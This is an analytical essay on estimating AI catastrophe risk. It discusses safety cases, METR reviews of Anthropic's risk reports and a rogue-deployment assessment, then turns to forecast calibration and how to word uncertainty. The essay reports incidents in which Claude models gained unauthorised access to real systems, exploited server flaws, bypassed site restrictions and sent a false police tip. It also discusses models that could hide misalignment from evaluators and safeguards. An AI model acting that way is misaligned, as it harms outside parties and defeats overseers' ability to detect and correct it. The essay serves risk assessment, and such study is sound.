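Claims can also be wrong for a shared reason. When an argument needs every claim to be true, shared errors make it more likely to hold than equally likely independent errors would, because the claims tend to fail together, which leaves more cases where none of them fails.

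| Eight claims, each 95% likely to be true | Chance that the argument holds |
|---|---|
| All needed, and no two are ever false together | 60% |
| All needed, and independent | 66% |
| Five back each other up, and all are independent | 85% |
| All needed, and always true or false together | 95% |

Backups can fail together when they share a source of error, as with the generators that used the same contaminated fuel. Covert capabilities could cause this kind of failure. Suppose that if models lack them, Anthropic has a 95% chance of being right that no unknown pervasive misalignment exists and a 95% chance of being right that its safeguards would stop any harm from it. Anthropic would then be wrong about both 0.25% of the time. If models have strong covert capabilities, they could hide their misalignment and also get past the safeguards, so suppose that both chances fall to 50%. Anthropic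 would then be wrong about both 25% of the time. With a 5% chance that models have such capabilities, the overall chance of being wrong about both is 0.95 × 0.25% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 1.5%, which is six times the figure for models without them.

### The weakest part of the argument

Of the eight claims, the one about covert capabilities deserves extra weight because much of the other evidence comes from searches that found nothing, and a model that could hide its behaviour would produce the same result. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also lists the possibility of sudden changes in abilities or tendencies as models grow.

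Redwood Research examines the same inference in Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, arguing that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Suppose the prior probability of such misalignment is 10% and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result then reduces the probability to about 1% if the assessment catches 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 5% if it catches half. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training models to misbehave and running the assessment on them, but misalignment that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

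Gaps in safeguards, like the one in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, add further doubt. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi writes that the August report's topics include an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a more dangerous model,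 the report is only weak evidence that these models are safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so any omissions from it could have misled them. That version contained examples that the public one leaves out, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because the report assesses Claude models.

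An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may not hold for long. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being misaligned in a way that would lead it to try, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.1%. If a later model has a 40% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises twentyfold to 2%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

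Barrett and colleagues raise the same problem with DeepMind's case, which relies on models lacking certain abilities. Developers deliberately improve some of those abilities because they also make a model more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state what observation would invalidate it. Anthropic's 2025 pilot extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

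METR has also accepted a conclusion in another area without finding the developer's evidence sufficient. Anthropic's February report rated the risk of catastrophe from AI that automates research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed in its May review, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted a low rating, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research.

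### AI agents inside four companies

METR also led a broader assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

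METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. "Plausibly" means that METR could not rule out such a deployment, though it did not report finding one.

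The reassuring part of this conclusion again depends on the AI systems' limited abilities. METR, whose assessment ended on 16 March, expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw unannounced until they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, and a company with alarming results would have the most reason to leave. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but they may not apply to companies that would refuse such an assessment.

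### The 2026 incidents as precursors

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from a single outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic reported that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape the test environment in the first three incidents.

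The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its testing of Mythos 5. Its researchers were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, including those of US federal, state and local agencies. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the actions included submitting forms, exploiting basic software flaws and getting around restrictions on public data. In one case, Mythos Preview hit an error on a university's analysis site and exploited a server flaw to finish its calculations. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world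 impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the earlier four.

Nuclear analysts would treat such events as precursors, but there is no agreed model for estimating how close these came to disaster. If an analyst gives each of the four break-ins a one-in-10,000 chance of having become a catastrophe, together they count as 0.04% of a catastrophe. At one in a million each, they count as 0.0004%. The incidents are more useful as evidence about particular claims in the safety argument than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

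These incidents are strong evidence that models sometimes take actions nobody authorised in order to complete a task. Anthropic explains most of the October cases as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Such persistence doesn't require a hidden long-term goal, and none of these accounts describes one. Anthropic thinks even the false police tip was an attempt to write example content for a form, with no intent to deceive. But a system with ordinary goals can still do great harm if it controls something important. Barrett and colleagues warn that ordinary unreliability could also cause severe harm without any misalignment.

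How much the four break-ins reveal about alignment depends on what the models believed. A model that attacks a real company while convinced that it is in a simulation has made a factual mistake, which is less worrying than a disposition to carry on after realising the target is real. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then retreated from that position. Both explanations can be partly true, since the misconfiguration gave the models access to real systems but did not determine what they did with it.

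The incidents are also evidence on the claim that Anthropic would stop harmful behaviour in time. Haiku sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One of the four break-ins dated from January but came to light only in August. The delay in finding the tip did little damage because the police system had already marked it as spam, but a similar delay would matter far more if the action were irreversible.

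The record provides less evidence about covert capabilities, because it would not include an action that a model had successfully hidden. Claude left transcripts of what it did, which is some evidence that it was not hiding anything.

The four break-ins are also difficult to turn into a rate. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. That search found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later found the fourth in a set that the search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Four incidents in that larger set is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower. The rate fell mainly because the larger set includes a great many transcripts in which Claude had little chance to do anything similar. The four incidents also involved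 the same partner and the same misconfiguration, so for some purposes they count as one event, like the two worms that followed a single leak in 2017.

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of a search method. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), and more often if its designers had the known incidents in mind.

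Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This should prevent many similar incidents, so a drop in incidents over the following months would be poor evidence that the models themselves had changed.

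## Checking calibration on rare events

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. This is easy to check for rain or elections, but hard for rare catastrophes. If one evaluator puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, next year will probably pass without one, as both expected, so it is hard to tell even whether the lower estimate is ten times too low.

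### Two scoring rules

Let f be the probability that a forecaster gave an event, and let o be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The two most common scores are:

Brier score = (f − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln f if the event happened, −ln(1 − f) if it did not

Lower Brier and logarithmic (log) scores are better, and organisers average each over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. Under either rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

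The table compares an accurate forecast of a 1% risk with one that is ten times too low.

| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Log score if the event happens | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Expected log score | 0.056 | 0.070 |

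Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, an increase of less than 1%. Forecasting 40% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, over 120 times as much. The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and 1% and 0.1% differ by less than a percentage point. The log score is more sensitive to ratios. The tenfold error raises it by 0.014, or a quarter, not far below the 0.020 added by forecasting 40% instead of 50%.

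The log score also enforces Cromwell's rule, because a forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens. Williams reports such a forecast from the 2022 tournament on extinction risks, where the median biorisk expert expected zero bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050.

Neither scoring rule makes up for a lack of events. If the true risk is 1% on each of 100 independent questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time scores better under both rules than one who correctly said 1%. By the rule of three, rejecting a 1% risk with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent questions without an event, and rejecting a 0.1% risk takes about 3,000.

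Organisers could write 300 questions about AI risk in an afternoon, but the answers would not be independent. Many might depend on whether one or two very capable models came out that year.

### What the tournaments have tested

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants and 172 questions, some of them about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

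But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a rule that always predicts no event scores well until one occurs. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

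To learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, the organisers compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, so the superforecasters' record does not show that their 0.4% estimate for extinction through AI is closer to the truth than the experts' 3%.

AI models have since caught up with the best human forecasters on short questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would draw level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. AI drew level in July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly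 above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets.

The human forecasts in that comparison are old, since the superforecasters last answered in 2024. The institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that they had also worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. However, a separate contest with up-to-date human forecasts supports the ForecastBench result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

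A more serious doubt for anyone interested in catastrophes is how much of the skill comes from market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on each market question, which is itself a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 entries against those prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests. (Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.)

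The effect is visible in the benchmark's own basic models, which the organisers ran with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 71, but few catastrophes have an actively traded market that could supply one.

ForecastBench also uses a version of the Brier score, so it has the weakness shown in the table. On the market questions they answered, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's. That margin is more than 200 times the penalty for reporting a 1% risk as 0.1%. A system could therefore underestimate every such risk tenfold and keep almost the same place in the ranking.

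### From short questions to catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute cites the ForecastBench benchmark as some reason to trust AIRO, its dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts. But AIRO's questions differ from the benchmark's in several ways that could matter.

Risk work relies heavily on conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the essay expected the models to improve gradually and thought they still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

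Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. Developers put the strongest safeguards on their most dangerous models, so a forecaster could correctly give a higher probability of an attack if a model has strong safeguards than if it has weak ones, even though the safeguards reduce the risk. Nobody can rerun a year without the safeguards to measure their effect, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

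Long time horizons also make calibration hard to check. Forecasters get frequent feedback on predictions about next month, but feedback on predictions about 2050 or 2100 will come too late to be useful. Williams cautions that superforecasters' records come largely from short-run questions and that nobody knows whether their skill carries over to long-run ones.

Finally, the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work poorly for AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a famous set of mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize) that year, but AI solved one within months.

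### Missed forecasts of AI progress

That was one of several misses in the same direction. XPT participants forecast results on three AI benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters gave the benchmark outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the gold-medal performance 2.3%. Experts gave higher probabilities of 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6%, in the same order, but these were still too low on average.

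How bad this is depends on whether the outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If one underlying trend drove them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures. Some specialists therefore treat the misses of recent years as one large correlated error, which well-calibrated forecasters should occasionally make, and see no need for forecasters to change their method. Others think forecasters rely too much on history and should instead extrapolate from how AI improves with scale. Four linked questions are not enough to show which view is right, but the misses have continued since.

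Two of them, described earlier, concern capabilities in the risk models. AI matched a top team on the virology test at least five years before most participants in the epidemic study expected it to. Claude Mythos made the worm survey's dates for elite exploits (2029 and 2031) look too late, although Halstead and Righetti note that none of the exploits it had demonstrated met all their criteria at once. For example, one gave full control of a FreeBSD server without any action by the victim, but too few machines run FreeBSD for the exploit to qualify.

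Other forecasts were close, and one was wrong in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. The table shows some of their median forecasts alongside those for the laboratory trial of novices.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
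| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench, the hacking test, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Chance that OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to "high" in 2025 | 30% | It did |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

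The fourth row is weak evidence of a mistake, since events with a 30% chance happen often. The same forecasters gave 60% and 65% to increases in OpenAI's ratings for cyber risk and autonomy, and both increases happened. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the three events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time.

The Cybench error matters because SaferAI's ransomware model uses Cybench scores to predict losses. An analyst who had entered the 62% forecast would have underestimated the modelled risk at the end of 2025, even if the rest of the model was correct.

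Forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on tests but overestimated how much models would help novices in the lab. Virologists made the largest error, with a median forecast of 40% for novices with AI, compared with 16% from superforecasters. Estimating the risk of an epidemic requires both quantities, and the two errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so it would be a mistake to raise every AI forecast.

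### Reactors and Space Shuttles

Engineers have had longer to compare their estimates with events. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated the chance of a core melting at an American nuclear plant at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics attacked the calculations, and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and criticised a summary for its soothing tone and for ignoring the uncertainty. The regulator accepted these findings and in January 1979 withdrew its endorsement of the study's reassuring conclusions. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report covered the withdrawal that month in its broadcast *Nuclear Reactors*.

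Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. American plants had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years, so the study's estimate implied at most a 2.5% chance of such an accident. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but later work also suggested that it was higher than the study's estimate. For 1969–1979, the rate from the first precursor analysis, described earlier, was about 46 times the WASH-1400 figure. For 1980–1981, it was about three times that figure. Some of the drop between the two periods reflects safer plants, so the differences from the WASH-1400 figure are not due only to errors in it.

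Yet the accident at Three Mile Island restored the reputation of WASH-1400, which had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as important causes of accidents. Both played a part at Three Mile Island. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the study with finding the key weaknesses in advance. A risk model can be right about how accidents happen even if its estimate of total risk is wrong. After every serious incident, builders of AI risk models can check whether their list of routes to harm already included the one that occurred.

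The Space Shuttle's record is clearer because the programme has ended. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 274 years. Working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. By the last flight in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

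| Risk per flight | Chance of no loss in the first 24 flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |

Before Challenger, the flight record was almost no use for choosing between the two estimates, because 24 safe flights were likely under either. The loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. If only these two estimates were possible, someone who was 99% sure of the managers' estimate before the launch should have been about 9% sure of it after the loss.

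The engineers did not have a large set of trials to work from either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point against the objection that AI risk is different because its probabilities rest on judgement. The risk also varied around the average of 1 in 68. NASA's later analysis put it near 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones, so the early crews had taken a much greater risk than the clean record suggested.

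### When the argument itself is wrong

A figure such as 1 in 100,000 usually comes from a calculation, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A risk assessment gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall probability mixes both cases, as with any conditional forecast:

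P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that an argument puts a risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

The result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the original figure from one in a million to one in a billion would make no practical difference.

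A 1% chance of a flaw seems realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 involved a model error. Its designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one type of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8.

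Their main example is particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in New York at below two in a billion per year, by an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated. There was in fact a gap. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed and closed the gap. (Their corrected estimate was lower still.)

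In legal scholarship, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is as likely to mean a lower risk as a higher one for ordinary probabilities, but that an estimate of one in a million has far more room to rise than to fall. Choosing a value for P(X | not A) is a harder problem, because there is rarely any evidence for it. If it is 0.01% instead of 1%, the answer in the example drops from one in 10,000 to about two in a million. Anyone using the correction should therefore state and defend this number, perhaps with a base rate from before the argument existed.

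The correction is small for most published estimates of AI risk. Righetti's starting figure of 0.15% a year for an epidemic would rise only to about 0.16% with the same two assumptions, and an estimate of 10% would fall slightly. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are far from tiny. The correction matters most when a developer argues that some harm is practically impossible, for example because a model lacks a necessary ability.

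A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. Suppose two arguments each support a risk of one in a million, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed one time in 10,000, and the overall risk is about two in a million. If a flaw in the first raises the chance of a flaw in the second to 50%, the overall risk is still about 51 in a million, half the figure for a single argument.

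### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

Forecasters can score their predictions about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, many of which resolve within months. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February it had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Anyone whose risk estimate assumed an eight-month doubling time could learn within half a year that this was too slow, without waiting for an attack.

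If a model of large disasters also predicts how often small ones happen, Ord and colleagues suggest comparing those predictions with the record. The worm survey included smaller disasters, but its forecasts can't be properly scored because they rest on assumptions that don't match the real 2026. One set assumed no further progress in AI. In that set, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 35%, that data-damaging worms would do between $100 million and $1 billion of damage in 2026. The other set assumed a freely available model that could help many hackers write elite exploits. Surveys that ask for conditional forecasts should also ask for one without conditions.

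Comparing answers from different methods can reveal errors even when no forecasting question resolves. The biorisk experts who expected no bioweapon attack with 100,000 deaths by 2050 also gave a median 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years of its appearance or release. Those answers may be compatible, since the questions may cover different periods and the pathogen could escape by accident. Williams suggests that people may instead have failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. An organiser who notices such a gap can ask the panel to explain it.

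Agreement between methods is stronger evidence if the teams using them work separately. Ord and colleagues recommend having outsiders repeat the calculations and setting up two opposing teams, a "red" team that argues there is a danger and a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively.

Developers could also record forecasts before they run their tests. For each new model, a team might write down a 90% range for every important result, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. About 18 of 20 such ranges should contain the true result. If only 12 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because well-calibrated ranges would contain 12 or fewer about once in 2,400 tries. Twenty results are enough for this check because it uses events that happen often, while 300 would be needed to reject a 1% risk. The results have to be reasonably independent, so it is better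 to spread them over several models and kinds of test.

Parry and colleagues recorded forecasts in this way before the laboratory trial finished, so they could later identify the 15 of 77 forecasters who predicted its results most accurately. Before seeing the results, this group gave a median 0.18% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. But the middle half of the group's answers ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a roughly 70-fold spread, so forecasters who had judged the laboratory work well still disagreed widely about what would follow it.

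## Reporting uncertainty to decision-makers

Forecasters whose estimates differ 70-fold still have to give a minister or a company board something usable, and many reports offer only a single word. When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could not tell from the words whether the estimate had risen by 10% or tenfold. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have long had the same problem, and they publish vocabularies that assign each word a range of probabilities.

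### Three vocabularies

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which divides the scale from 1% to 99% into seven adjoining bands. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" with small gaps between its seven bands, described in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses overlapping bands, set out in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). The table compares the lower ends of the three scales.

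| | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest term | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Remote chance", above 0% to about 5% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |
| Second-lowest term | "Very unlikely", 5–20% | "Highly unlikely", about 10–20% | "Very unlikely", 0–10% |
| Third-lowest term | "Unlikely", 20–45% | "Unlikely", about 25–35% | "Unlikely", 0–33% |
| A risk of 4% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
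| A risk of 0.4% | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| A risk of 0.04% | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |

The scales work well enough for ordinary events, but most estimates of catastrophic risk fall in or below the lowest category. If an event would kill 10 million people, risks of 4%, 0.4% and 0.04% mean 400,000, 40,000 and 4,000 expected deaths, yet a British analyst would call all three a "remote chance". The same term covers both median forecasts from the epidemic survey, 0.3% and 1.5%, so a reader given only the term would not see the fivefold increase that experts expected from AI.

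The assessment behind the UK's National Risk Register generally includes events with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The yardstick's lowest band covers everything from there to about 5%, a 5,000-fold range, so writers need to give a number, or at least an order of magnitude, for risks below 1%.

All three systems also rate confidence separately from likelihood, because an evaluator with 1,000 test results and another with a hunch may both say 1%. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement between experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, which are not probabilities. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex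 and changeable the subject is.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily confuse the two. The US adopted its rules on confidence after the invasion of Iraq. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it, and that estimate and the 9/11 attacks led Congress to require reviews of how analysts express uncertainty.

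The IPCC guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues also covers when to withhold a probability. If scientists barely understand a process, they should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. As the evidence improves, they can give a direction of change, then an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full distribution. The guidance also warns against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". An AI evaluator could reasonably report different risks at different levels of precision, for example by giving a range for damage from computer worms but only describing the evidence about loss of control.

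### What readers understand

Readers often ignore the official definitions of terms such as "very unlikely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term, such as "less than 10%" after "very unlikely".

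When the text gave no numbers, people's median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Putting numbers next to the words lowered it to 17%, still well above the official limit of 10%. Across four terms, the numbers also reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The separate table of definitions helped less, raising the share of people's ranges that were fully consistent with the definitions from 13% to 19%. Double negatives in some sentences may have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

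Budescu's team later repeated the study with about 10,000 people in 24 countries. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether numerical probabilities work better without words such as "likely". They gave 1,202 people a fictional intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used "likely" or "unlikely", a range of 60–90% or 10–40%, or both the word and the range. On all three measures of agreement, readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Mandel and Irwin found no advantage in adding words to the numbers.

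None of these studies used probabilities as small as those in AI risk. If readers overestimate small probabilities in the same way, some will read a "very low" risk of one in 1,000 as about one in three.

The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Writers may also prefer words because vague language can help them persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people used language strategically when they wanted to sway the reader. In one of them, academics described research results to government policymakers. This doesn't show that any AI developer has done the same, but a company reporting on its own product has an interest in what the reader concludes.

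Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when an event given a low probability happened, forecasters who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words, but the reverse was true when it did not happen. Catastrophes are rare, so in most years this effect would favour forecasters who use words.

Some officials may fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 people on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The text gave a single figure, a figure with a numerical range,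 or a figure with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

| Average trust score | Figure only | With a range | With a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

In one experiment, a numerical range made no significant difference to trust in a number or its source, but a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered both. In a second experiment, the verbal statement again reduced trust in the number, but not in the source. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 10,519 people, which found that a range around Covid-19 statistics might slightly lower trust in the number, with no effect on trust in the source.

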